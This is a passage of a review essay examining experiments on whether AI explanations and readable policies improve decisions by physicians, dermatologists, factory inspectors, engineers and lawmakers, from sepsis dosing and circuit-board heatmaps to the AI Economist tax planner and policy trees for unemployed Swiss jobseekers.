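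Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than they would have by always following it. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a neighbouring treatment, for example by accepting the amount of fluid but changing the vasopressor. These neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than treatments further from the recommendation. One physician wrote that the advice "felt like someone else was watching over me".

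The physicians reconsidered bad recommendations by going back to the patient's record, and they didn't need to know how the network had found similar cases. This is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can reconsider a decision without an explanation.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that the advice helped. Physicians who ignored it would have scored about 47 percent, not 32, and the difference between 47.1 and 56.3 percent may be due to chance. Physicians who saw the advice copied the recommended treatment exactly in 26.8 percent of decisions, while unaided physicians chose it in 8 percent, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. So some physicians improved on bad advice while others followed it. The experiment didn't compare advice with and without explanations, so explanations might have helped the physicians who followed bad advice.

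Physicians who saw a list of treatments to avoid made significantly worse decisions than those who saw one recommendation, although the list was meant to make them think for themselves. One might have expected the opposite from earlier experiments, in which people relied less on an AI that gave evidence and no recommendation. But a list of treatments to avoid contains no evidence for or against the physician's own plan, and 23 participants complained that they would rather see what to do. Sivaraman and colleagues suspect that the simplest advice left physicians more attention for the patient.

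### Unsafe doses at a simulated bedside

These experiments took place on a screen. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used a hospital's simulation suite with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor and an experimenter who played the nurse. Nineteen intensive care physicians examined the patient and chose doses, then saw an AI recommendation and could change the doses. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made some of them unsafe. The screen showed four kinds of explanation at once, including similar cases from the training data and the readings that mattered most.

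If explanations protect patients, physicians should look at them more when the advice seems wrong. Eye-tracking glasses showed that the physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. But nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation. Each explanation got about 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance.

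The physicians mostly avoided unsafe vasopressor doses. On average, their final prescriptions differed from the unsafe recommendations by 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute and from the safe ones by 0.04. But for fluids, their final doses were about as close to the unsafe recommendations as to the safe ones. This is hard to interpret because the distance also depends on how extreme the researchers made each recommended dose.

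Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that nineteen people are too few to show that physicians don't use explanations when they need them. Looking at an explanation for longer also doesn't prove that someone understood it. But the study does give more reason to doubt ratings. Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, and their ratings of each type didn't match how much they looked at it.

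The wider simulation research also suggests that physicians are willing to change a dose when they see advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), they did so in 105 of 228 trials. Their first doses had varied widely even though everyone had the same information. The study found no significant link between how unusual a physician's first doses were and how well that physician stopped unsafe advice.

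Doctors in other fields have done much worse with bad advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of a skin problem in which only 10 percent of 50 general practitioners disagreed with an AI that was wrong. They also cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants, in which explanations didn't protect clinicians from deliberately bad recommendations.

### Reasons that a dermatologist would give

In the sepsis experiments, doctors often couldn't connect the listed readings to the recommended dose. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that should be easier to use. The network in that study names features that dermatologists look for to tell a melanoma from a harmless mole, and marks them on the image. On images from outside its development data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network,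 at 76.9 percent compared with 77.1.

Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, first with the network's predictions and then with predictions and explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that a dermatologist got right, rose from 79.9 to 82.7 percent. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

But the explanations may not account for all of the improvement. The dermatologists saw the same images in both rounds, and the round with explanations always came second, so some of them may have done better just because they had a second look. A group that saw the predictions without explanations twice would have shown how much this mattered.

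The gain is also small for each dermatologist. If half the images were melanomas, one more correct answer would raise a dermatologist's balanced accuracy by 6.25 points, so the average gain of 2.8 points equals less than half a correct answer each. The effect also varied widely: 34 dermatologists improved, 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse. Some of the 20 may have done worse by chance because the test was short, but a hospital can't assume from the average gain that explanations will help all its staff.

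Eye tracking showed that the dermatologists fixated more on complex lesions and on cases where they and the AI disagreed. Those cases warrant closer attention, but more fixations can also be a sign of confusion. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), an earlier study, found that similar explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system. Accuracy is a better measure than either, and the later study found a modest improvement in it.

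### A decision tree that explains a chatbot

Supporters of interpretable policies often recommend decision trees. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung conditions with advice from a conversational AI, which presented its reasons as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Each doctor diagnosed 40 patients, and the researchers made the AI less reliable for half of them.

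The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although Chu and colleagues had predicted that doctors would be most accurate and fastest with the tree. The tree required the least mental effort, flowcharts took the longest, and doctors trusted and preferred the highlighted text most. As in the dosing experiments, doctors' preferences were a poor guide to which format helped them.

The test was probably too easy to show a difference in accuracy between formats. Doctors read each case before they saw the AI's advice, then picked one of three diagnoses, and they got 95.5 percent right even with the less reliable AI.

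More importantly, the tree was a post-hoc explanation of a chatbot's diagnosis. The result suggests that physicians find trees easy to follow, which is encouraging for interpretable policies, but we can learn little from it about whether they would make better decisions if a tree made the recommendations.

### Why counting successful studies says so little

There are many small experiments with conflicting results, so reviewers often count how many favoured explanations. Jackson and colleagues, who included only studies with at least 30 participants, found 13 that tested whether explanations changed clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. In three studies, explanations did more harm when the AI was wrong, because clinicians accepted its mistakes more often.

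In the review, explanations of the AI's output for a particular patient improved performance more than general information about the model's design and overall accuracy did. This comparison is close to the one between explaining a decision and explaining a policy, but the general information was more like a model card than a readable policy.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. For each outcome, the table gives the results from the studies that measured it directly.

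| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Protection against overreliance | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Decisions improved in about two thirds of the studies that measured them. This is limited evidence for explanations, because the count ignores how much decisions improved and how many clinicians took part in each study. Ten clinicians or fewer took part in 33 of the 51 studies, and Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk.

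The count also doesn't separate the effect of explanations from the effect of the AI's predictions. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study of 35 neurosurgeons as a positive result because their accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5 percent without AI to 88.5 percent with AI and heatmaps. But the same surgeons scored 87.7 percent with the AI's predictions alone. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from the predictions, and the 0.8 points added by the heatmaps weren't statistically significant. Haag's pooled results for many kinds of tasks show the same pattern.

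Even a real improvement in decisions can hide overreliance. The lay people who read language-model explanations of moles gained 7.7 points overall, which would be counted as a success, but they lost 21.1 points when the network was wrong. Most test sets contain many more right predictions than wrong ones, so an explanation that makes people follow the AI more will usually raise their average score. The same effect could explain the 24 studies in which trust rose, which don't show whether the AI deserved that trust.

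Only six of the 51 imaging studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the AI's mistakes, for example by including wrong predictions on purpose. The two with good results tested designs meant to prevent overreliance, one of which gave clinicians contrasting explanations. In one of the two with bad results, clinicians followed the AI in 86 percent of the cases that the researchers had included because the AI was wrong.

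## Experiments with factory workers

One of the clearest benefits of explanations in any experiment with professionals comes from a factory, although the argument that people need reasons to decide well seemed weakest for factory workers, who can often check a part themselves. Their ability to check may be why the explanations helped. An explanation that shows people where to look is most useful when they can judge what they find there, as Fok and Weld's account predicts. Most of the evidence is about inspection, where workers get an explanation of one output at a time. There seems to be much less evidence about policies for running a factory, such as rules for scheduling work or maintaining machines.

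### Circuit boards at Siemens

The first experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) took place at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Forty-eight workers, with almost 14 years' experience on average, each inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards and approved or rejected every board. They had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds a board. Twenty-eight of the boards had a defect, such as a missing or wrong component.

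All the workers saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI's quality score between 0 and 100. They knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it made them. The researchers randomly assigned some workers to see only the score and others to see the same score with a heatmap marking where on the board the defect might be.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
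|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |

The difference in balanced accuracy is 7.7 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 3.3 to 12.0. Both groups took about five seconds a board, so the heatmaps didn't slow the work. They also reduced both underreliance and overreliance. By contrast, in several of the experiments with physicians and lay people, explanations either changed little or made people follow the AI more even when it was wrong.

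The result holds up fairly well. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Their main analysis excludes eight of the 56 workers, six of them because they ran out of time, and five of those six had seen only the score. But when Senoner and colleagues included all eight, the difference was 8.1 points. One of the researchers has received funding from Siemens, and Senoner now runs EthonAI, an industrial AI company, so a replication by people with no stake in the result would be welcome.

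### Ten boards and half a board

The AI was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, flagging three good ones and missing two defective ones. Overruling 96.9 percent of its mistakes instead of 86.4 percent therefore means catching 4.8 mistakes per worker instead of 4.3, a difference of about half a mistake. Following 98.6 percent of its 195 correct predictions instead of 93.5 percent means about ten more correct judgements per worker. So about 95 percent of the extra correct judgements came from following correct predictions.

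Workers without heatmaps missed five defective boards on average. Since the AI missed only two, they must have approved at least three boards that it had correctly flagged. Perhaps they couldn't find the defect in a few seconds without a heatmap to show them where it was, and decided that the AI was wrong.

Workers with only the score would have done better by copying the AI every time. Workers with heatmaps beat the AI, but by less than a point, so a manager who looked only at these figures might let the AI inspect the boards alone. The reason to keep the workers is that dust or different lighting can cause an AI to make many more than five mistakes in 200. Workers with heatmaps caught nearly all of the AI's mistakes, which would matter much more if there were many of them, but the experiment didn't test that situation.

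The experiment with factory workers also had no group without AI, so it can't show how much the score helped. The researchers added such a group when they repeated the task with 430 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Balanced accuracy was 72.4 percent without AI, 81.4 percent with the score and 87.6 percent with the score and heatmap. Even these lay people overruled more of the AI's wrong predictions when they had heatmaps (79.1 percent, compared with 65.8 percent with only the score), probably because anyone can compare two pictures of a circuit board. But like the factory workers, they would have done much better by copying the AI.

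### Understanding the AI or knowing where to look

According to the study's supplement, the AI at Siemens compared each photograph with photographs of faultless boards and scored the similarity. The heatmap marked where the photograph differed most from the faultless ones, so it showed roughly what the AI had measured and was much less likely to mislead than a heatmap for a large neural network.

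The heatmap also showed workers where the suspected defect was, such as near the top left corner, which they couldn't learn from the score. Senoner and colleagues argue that the heatmap gave the AI no additional information, because the prediction was the same, but the location was new to the workers. A colleague who knew nothing about the AI might have helped just as much by pointing at the same spot. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of understanding the AI from the benefit of being shown where to look. Researchers could separate the two by giving one group a plain arrow to the suspected defect without explaining where the arrow came from.

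The workers' questionnaires suggest that the heatmaps mattered more for showing workers where to look than for explaining the AI's outputs. Workers with heatmaps rated the clarity of the AI's explanations 5.0 out of 7 on average, and workers who had received no explanations rated it 4.6. The two groups rated their trust in the AI 5.0 and 4.9, and their ratings of its usefulness in their jobs were almost identical.

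*Augmented intelligence*, a World Economic Forum article by Senoner and Feuerriegel, calls explainability the missing ingredient for getting manufacturers to adopt AI, partly because it builds trust. These ratings give that claim little support. The heatmaps didn't make workers noticeably keener on the AI, but they did make them better at inspecting boards, which is the more important result.

### Radiologists and doubtful shadows

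Senoner and colleagues used the same design with 113 radiologists in the United States. Each looked at 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lung lesion, a patch of abnormal tissue that can be cancer. Some saw only an AI's score, and others also saw a heatmap.

Radiologists' balanced accuracy was 79.1 percent with the score and 83.8 percent with the heatmap, while the AI alone reached 82.2 percent. Both groups of radiologists found 90.4 percent of the lesions, compared with 71.4 percent for the AI, so the heatmaps improved accuracy only on healthy patients. Radiologists with heatmaps correctly cleared about 33 of the 43 healthy X-rays, compared with about 29 in the other group. This would spare some patients an unnecessary CT scan.

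As in the factory, radiologists with heatmaps followed more of the AI's right predictions than those without, 82.1 percent compared with 72.4. But unlike the factory workers, they overruled fewer of its wrong predictions, 50.8 percent compared with 57.7. The AI was again wrong about only five images, so this is a difference of a third of an image per radiologist, and Senoner and colleagues report no test of whether it could be due to chance. These figures are too weak to show that heatmaps made radiologists worse at catching errors, but they show no sign of the improvement that the factory workers had.

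A likely reason is that the workers can check the marked area more easily than the radiologists can. If a heatmap marks a corner of a circuit board, the worker can see whether a component is there. A radiologist looking at a marked patch of lung may see a faint shadow that could be a lesion or a blood vessel. The heatmap shows which shadow influenced the AI, but not what the shadow is. The researchers relied on a similar contrast when they chose a task for the lay people. They point out that a faultless board always looks the same, while healthy chests can look very different from one another.

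There are other possible reasons, though. The X-ray AI was less accurate than the one in the factory. It was also a neural network, so its heatmaps may have been less faithful. Two other heatmap methods produced similar pictures, with average correlations of 0.92 and 0.63, so the result is less likely to depend on the choice of method. But several methods can produce similar heatmaps that all misrepresent the network. An experiment that varied only how easy the answer was to check would be better evidence than a comparison of two professions.

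### Boxes around the wrong chocolate bar

The Siemens experiment had only five mistakes, so it shows little about what happens when an explanation is wrong. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) made explanations wrong on purpose in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*. In each of their two experiments, 30 volunteers at a German university pretended to inspect chocolate in a factory.

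Each picture showed a mould with 81 chocolate bars, at most one of which was faulty. Before each picture, participants read whether an AI had classified the mould as faulty. They then had five seconds to decide for themselves. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The AI was fictional, so the researchers could control when its verdicts and boxes were wrong.

The second experiment used only hairline fractures, the hardest fault to spot. The table gives the share of wrong decisions in each situation.

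| What the AI did | Share of pictures | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a real fault, box in the right place | 47% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Reported a real fault, box in the wrong place | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed a fault | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Correctly reported no fault | 23% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Reported a fault that wasn't there | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Across all the pictures, boxes cut errors from 24.3 to 12.5 percent and the average time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. Only the first two rows show differences in errors that are unlikely to be due to chance, and boxes reduced errors in one of them but increased errors in the other.

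In the second row, the AI was right that the mould was faulty but put the box in the wrong place. Anyone who simply believed the AI would have decided correctly, but many participants checked the box, saw a good bar and approved the mould. Eye tracking supports this account. When the box was in the wrong place, participants looked at the real fault in 54 percent of the pictures, compared with 75 percent when there were no boxes, and they spent a second less searching the rest of the mould. Most participants shortened the search, and few skipped it altogether.

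So an explanation can mislead people because they check it. They saw correctly that the marked bar was fine but wrongly concluded that the other 80 were too.

The results without boxes also help explain what happened at Siemens. When the AI correctly reported a fault but didn't show where it was, participants approved the mould about 30 percent of the time. They seem to have rejected the warning because they couldn't confirm it, as the Siemens workers did with flagged boards.

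The harm from misplaced boxes depends on how common they are. If people always reacted as they did here, boxes would reduce errors on faults that the AI reports as long as more than about 45 percent of the boxes were in the right place. Most real systems could probably meet that threshold. But the misplaced boxes may not be spread evenly across kinds of fault. If a system usually marks the wrong place for one kind, workers could approve most of the products with that fault while the factory's average error rate still looks excellent.

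The first experiment, with six kinds of fault that were mostly easier to see, had the same pattern with smaller effects. Errors fell from 19.3 to 5.0 percent when the box was in the right place and rose from 17.2 to 27.4 percent when it was in the wrong one. However, the participants weren't factory workers and nothing depended on their decisions. Two thirds of the moulds were faulty, far more than in a real chocolate factory, and people who rarely see a fault might search differently.

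Both studies also treat every product as either good or defective. Inspectors often have to decide whether a slightly imperfect product is good enough, and then they may have nothing to check an explanation against. In *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, Müller and Knoll later tested whether explanations can shift the standard people apply in such cases.

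### Finding out why chips fail

Inspection removes bad products, but a factory would rather not make them. Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, worked with Hitachi ABB Power Grids, which makes semiconductors for high-power equipment. A chip goes through many processes, and a manufacturer can record thousands of measurements for each one without knowing which of them explain why some chips fail. The researchers proceeded roughly as follows:

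1. They trained a model on old production records to predict the yield, the share of chips that work, from the measurements.
2. They used SHAP to estimate how much each measurement contributed to the predictions.
3. They combined these contributions to rank the processes by how much of the variation in yield each one accounted for.
4. They chose changes to the most important processes and tested them in a field experiment.

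They looked for variation because it shows that improvement is possible. If a process gives bad results only some of the time, engineers can try to avoid the conditions that go with them, for example by adjusting a temperature or sending the chips through different machines.

In the field experiment, the loss of yield was 21.7 percent lower than the average in the earlier data. For instance, if 10 percent of chips had been failing, 7.8 percent would fail after the changes. The company then used the method on another chip and reduced the loss by 51.3 percent.

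These gains are large and come from real production. But the study measured them against the factory's earlier performance, and no group of engineers received the same advice without explanations. The study therefore shows that the whole procedure worked, but not how much of the gain was due to the explanations.

However, it isn't obvious what unexplained advice would have looked like. The researchers point out that a computer could choose the best change only if experts first listed every possible change to every process, which would be impractical. So the software showed engineers where the problem probably was, and they had to work out what to do about it rather than accept or reject a recommended action. Unlike inspectors, people who have to invent a solution need to know something about causes.

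This study comes closer than the inspection experiments to asking what people can learn from a model as a whole. Even so, the engineers didn't receive an interpretable policy. They received a ranking of likely causes and wrote the new policy themselves. They also had good reason not to take the ranking on faith, because a model can rely on a coincidence in old records. Senoner and Feuerriegel write that the experts compared the explanations with what they already knew and designed experiments to confirm the causes. Process experts can spend weeks doing this. A machine operator who has to respond to an alarm can't. (Where software adjusts the plant by itself, nobody has to accept each setting, and the question is whether people can supervise it.)

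### Advice on schedules and maintenance

An operator who receives a work schedule, or a warning to stop a machine for repairs, is in a position more like the physician's, because the advice affects what happens later and the operator can't confirm it by looking at a photograph. A direct test would be to give some operators advice with reasons and others the same advice without reasons, then compare how well they run the factory. Few studies seem to come close to this, and the ones that do are small or took place outside factories.

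In *Do Users Exploit XAI-saliency Maps in AI-supported Decision Making?* (2025), Azadi, Schobesberger and colleagues gave ten people a maintenance task from textile fibre production. Each made 20 decisions with a model's help, and some also saw heatmaps of the data behind the model's output. The people with heatmaps behaved somewhat more like experts, but they also trusted the model more and looked less at the data. With ten people split between two groups, one unusually trusting person could produce much of the difference, so the study is weak evidence for either a benefit or a harm.

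An explanation can take up time that people would otherwise spend checking for mistakes. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested a prototype that recommends changes to hospital nurses' shifts, a problem much like assigning workers to machines. Participants welcomed its explanations, and several said that reasons made them more willing to act on the advice. But the explanations didn't significantly change how many recommendations they accepted or how confident they were in their decisions. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the explanation instead of the shift plan, where they would have had to look to find a mistake. People in the chocolate experiments also searched less when they had something marked for them.

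*Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (2025) describes a test in which 28 employees of a company called Terranova had to repair schedules that were inefficient or impossible to carry out. They did half of the tasks by hand and half with a tool that explains schedules. The researchers measured whether the new schedule was workable and as good as possible, whether people had calculated its cost correctly, and how long they took. This tests performance directly, which is better than measuring acceptance, but it compares a tool with no tool. If people do better with the tool, the explanations may not be the reason, because the software also helps with the calculations.

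The explanations on offer may also be the wrong kind. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of research on manufacturing, concludes that methods such as SHAP produce results that data scientists can interpret but that operators can rarely act on. Its example is a system that monitors workers for fatigue. The explanation names the movement of the chest and the maximum heart rate as the main signs, and a dashboard displays a fatigue score. A supervisor who reads this still doesn't know whether to give the worker a break, move them to another station or change the next shift. A short rule could say so directly, for example "if the score stays above 70 for ten minutes, swap this worker with someone on a lighter task". (The rule is invented, and somebody would have to test whether it helps.)

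Designers are working on explanations that suit the shop floor better. *Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection* proposes adjusting the amount of detail to how uncertain the AI is and how dangerous a mistake would be. It also proposes different displays for trays that workers inspect periodically and for a moving conveyor belt. The paper presents two prototypes and a plan for evaluating them, so we don't yet know whether they would help workers make better decisions.

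None of these studies gave operators a readable policy for scheduling or maintenance and measured how well they used it. The closest experiment is still the virtual kitchen, where players who read one well-chosen rule about assigning tasks finished their orders faster. Assigning cooks to burgers is a scheduling problem, so a factory could run the same test. It could give some shift supervisors a rule taken from its scheduling software, give others only the software's instructions, and compare their output over a few months.

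## Lawmaking: machine-designed public policies and studies of officials

Legislators vote on whole rules, so they have a more obvious use than physicians or factory workers for a policy they can read in full. Researchers have trained algorithms to design such rules in simulated economies and in games with real players. One of these projects compared an opaque policy with a readable copy of it.

### Drafting, forecasting and designing

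An algorithm can draft the text of a law, forecast what a bill would do, or design the rule itself. A lawmaker has to understand different things in each case.

Drafting requires the least understanding of the algorithm, because the legislature enacts the words of a bill and anyone can read them. In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a new office that is to use AI to help write and amend laws. Lawmakers have to check AI-drafted text for mistakes and for exemptions nobody asked for, as they would if a lobbyist had written it, though a program can produce far more pages to check. An American agency would still have to justify a regulation that a language model had drafted.

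Some programs predict the effects of a policy but leave the choice to lawmakers. If a program predicts that a higher top tax rate will raise 2 billion a year, a lawmaker needs to know what reaction from high earners the forecast is based on, and how far off the program's earlier forecasts were. An opaque model with a good enough record could be more useful than a readable formula. But governments don't change the top rate often, so a long record may not exist.

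Lawmakers have to understand the most when an algorithm designs the policy. They have to understand the rule, the goal the algorithm was optimizing for, and the evidence that the rule would achieve that goal in the real world.

### How the AI Economist learned to set taxes

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, built a small simulated economy and trained a neural network, the "planner", to set its taxes. Four or ten agents move around a grid, collect and trade wood and stone, and build houses for coins. Some agents are more skilled and earn more per house. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket. Its inputs include the agents' trades but not their skill levels. The simulation then divides the tax revenue equally among the agents.

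The agents and the planner all learn by reinforcement learning. An agent tries to increase its utility,

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

where C is its coins after tax, L is the work it has done, and η, a positive number, sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. The planner tries to increase social welfare. The researchers defined this in two ways, as equality multiplied by productivity and as average utility with more weight on low earners, and trained planners for each.

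Training is difficult because a change in taxes changes what is worth doing, and a change in behaviour changes which taxes are best. Zheng and colleagues therefore staged it:

1. The agents learn to earn coins while work costs them little and there are no taxes.
2. The researchers phase in the full cost of work and then taxes, at largely random rates, so that the agents learn to respond to many different schedules.
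3. The planner starts learning which rates increase social welfare.
4. The agents adapt to the planner's rates and the planner adapts to the agents, over and over.

The researchers first tried the method on a simpler economy for which the economist Emmanuel Saez had derived a formula for the best tax rates. The network arrived at nearly the same rates. In the house-building economy with four agents, it beat the Saez formula by 12 percent on equality times productivity and by 8 percent on weighted utility. With ten agents, the gains were 8.6 and 2 percent.

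The schedule it learned for four agents looks strange. The highest rates apply to income between 39 and 160 coins, and the lowest to income just below and just above that range. Zheng and colleagues write that they can't give an intuitive explanation of the schedules because the simulated economies are too complex. They add that the results are not ready for use as real public policy.

### What a tax table can settle

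The planner is opaque, but each schedule it produces is a short table that citizens could read. If a legislature enacted the planner itself and let it reset the rates every year, nobody could read the policy, only each year's table.

A lawmaker could find a loophole by reading the table and calculating by hand, without knowing anything about the network. For example, an invented schedule of the same shape has a rate of 30 percent on the first 9 coins, 10 percent from 9 to 39, 60 percent from 39 to 160 and 10 percent from 160 to 510. Someone who earns 150 coins a year for two years pays 72.3 each year, or 144.6 in total. Someone who earns 290 coins in one year and 10 in the next pays 91.3 and 2.8, or 94.1 in total, on the same income. High earners in the simulation learned to shift income between years in this way.

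However, readers can't tell from the table whether the loophole matters. The learned schedule had the best results in the simulation despite the loophole, but whether it would do best in a real country depends on how well the simulation represents one.

Zheng and colleagues did find one reason to keep a rate low when they experimented with the simulation. Raising the tax on income between 204 and 510 coins made the two least skilled agents poorer, although neither earned enough to pay it, because the best builder bought less wood and stone from them. Lawmakers could debate that reason, since people often argue that taxing high earners hurts their suppliers. They could object, for example, that most countries don't depend on one builder.

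*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of tax schedules depends on which measure of welfare the researchers choose and on which behaviour the simulation leaves out. The agents can't emigrate or hire an accountant, for example. The choice of measure mattered even when comparing two ordinary schedules. The Saez formula always beat a simplified version of the US federal income tax on weighted utility, but the federal schedule often won on equality times productivity. Choosing between those goals is a political decision, and reading the tax schedules wouldn't make it easier.

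A readable method can also rest on a bad assumption that readers may miss. The Saez formula needs a number for how strongly incomes respond to taxes. A typical estimate from the simulated data was about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3, largely because it ignores how agents affect one another through trade.

Newer projects use language models in these simulations. In *LLM Economist* (2025), each worker is a language model that is given an invented biography and decides how much to work. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a language model sets the taxes. Workers simulated by language models may behave more like people than agents that only maximise a formula do. But a lawmaker would have to ask whether a language model playing a plumber responds to a tax as real plumbers do.

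### A redistribution rule that people voted for

Zheng and colleagues had to choose the planner's goal themselves. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues instead trained an algorithm to find a rule that people would vote for.

In their game, one player receives 10 coins each round and three others receive between 2 and 10 each. Players decide how many coins to put into a common fund, the fund grows by 60 percent, and a rule divides it among them. Suppose the richest player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other three have 2 coins each and contribute all of them. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins, and three simple rules would divide it very differently.

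| Rule for dividing the fund | Richest player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The algorithm learned its own rule in four steps:

1. The researchers recorded people playing the game.
2. They trained neural networks to play and vote as those people did.
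3. They used reinforcement learning to find a rule that won as many of these virtual players' votes as possible.
4. They tested the rule on new people, added the new games to the data, and repeated the process.

In the main experiment, 2,508 people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, then voted for the one they wanted to play again. The learned rule won 66.2 percent of votes against equal shares, 60.8 percent against shares in proportion to coins contributed, and 54.5 percent against shares in proportion to the fraction contributed. It did not beat this last rule when starting wealth was most unequal.

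The learned rule also rewards people for the fraction of their coins they contribute, but it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. Koster and colleagues call it readily interpretable because it ignores earlier rounds, so a chart can show how it divides the fund for every combination of contributions. The players didn't see this chart and had to learn each rule from experience. Their votes are therefore evidence against the idea that people accept a policy only if someone explains it. But the players had tried both rules before they voted, which people can't do with two tax systems before an election.

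The experiment also shows that a rule can depend heavily on the simulated people used to train it. The researchers trained another version on virtual players who maximised their own earnings instead of imitating humans. When starting wealth was unequal, this version paid mostly the poorer players and neglected the richest one. With real people, the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. The original rule was preferred by 57.2 percent of participants. A legislator could see from charts of both rules which one neglected the richest player, but not how that player would react.

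### A simple copy of an opaque planner

A later paper, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), compared a readable public policy with an opaque one more directly. It used a game in which a planner divides a common pool among four players each round. Players keep some of what they get and return the rest, which grows by 40 percent. If they return too little, the pool runs out and the game ends.

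The researchers trained a neural network with a memory to act as planner. It kept the game going well, but its policy was hard to explain. They studied its behaviour and found that it shared more equally when the pool was full. It also cut off players who returned nothing, but usually let them back in after a few rounds. They then wrote a formula that did something similar:

player's allocation = w × (equal share) + (1 − w) × (share in proportion to what the player returned last round)

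w = (R / 200)²²

R is the size of the pool, which can't exceed 200. When the pool is full, w is 1 and everyone gets the same. At 190, w falls to 0.32, and at 150 it is about 0.002. So the rule is to reward people for what they return until the pool is almost full, and then share equally.

In the first comparison with real players, total earnings were similar under the formula and the network, but the formula spread them more equally. The researchers then retrained the network on more data and compared the two again, with 80 groups of four players for each. This time players earned more in total under the network, but their earnings were still more equal under the formula. Players clearly preferred the formula, which they rated as fairer and easier to understand.

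This is encouraging evidence for interpretable policies, and unlike most experiments with physicians, it tests a whole policy. People experienced both planners and did as well, or nearly as well, under the readable one. Their preference is harder to interpret because the researchers had explained to players how the formula would behave, which they couldn't do for the network. Players may have liked the explanation, the equality or both. The formula also came from people studying the network and working out what mattered, not from a program that searches for readable policies. Such study may be much harder for a national tax system than for a game with one pool.

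Some of the AI Economist's developers instead trained a readable policy from the start. In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) simulated the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States. In the simulation, states decide how strictly to close businesses and the federal government decides how much to pay citizens. Each policy depends on a weighted sum of its inputs, so the weights show what it responds to, such as vaccination rates. The simulated policies did better than governments had, by the researchers' own measure of health and economic results. Trott and colleagues argue that a real public policy should be simple enough for people to accept, and shouldn't change too often or too sharply. A legislature could build limits on change into the training, for example by ruling out policies that double a tax rate from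 one year to the next.

### Policy trees for people looking for work

Governments also have to decide who gets a place on a public programme. A policy tree is a short decision tree that makes this kind of choice. An ordinary decision tree learns to predict an outcome, while a policy tree learns to assign people so that the average outcome is as good as possible:

1. A model estimates from past records how each person would do on each programme.
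2. A computer searches through the trees of a given depth and works out the average result if everyone followed each tree.
3. It keeps the tree with the best average.

*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* applies this to Swiss records of 64,262 unemployed people. The programmes include computer courses, vocational courses and help with job searches. The outcome is how many months a person worked in the 31 months after the programme began. The tree has three levels of questions, about age, past earnings and whether the person has a degree. The researchers adjusted it to treat men and women, and Swiss and foreign jobseekers, more equally.

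| Who or what assigns the programmes | Estimated months in work |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers, as recorded | 14.53 |
| The same computer course for everyone | 17.87 |
| Readable tree, adjusted for fairness | 17.88 |
| Black box | 18.17 |

People would work about nine fewer days each under the tree than under the black box, which seems a small loss for a rule that a legislature can read. But the tree gains only about a quarter of a day per person over sending everyone on a computer course. The tree's small loss is therefore weak support for Rudin's view that readable models can match opaque ones, because even the black box gained little by treating people differently.

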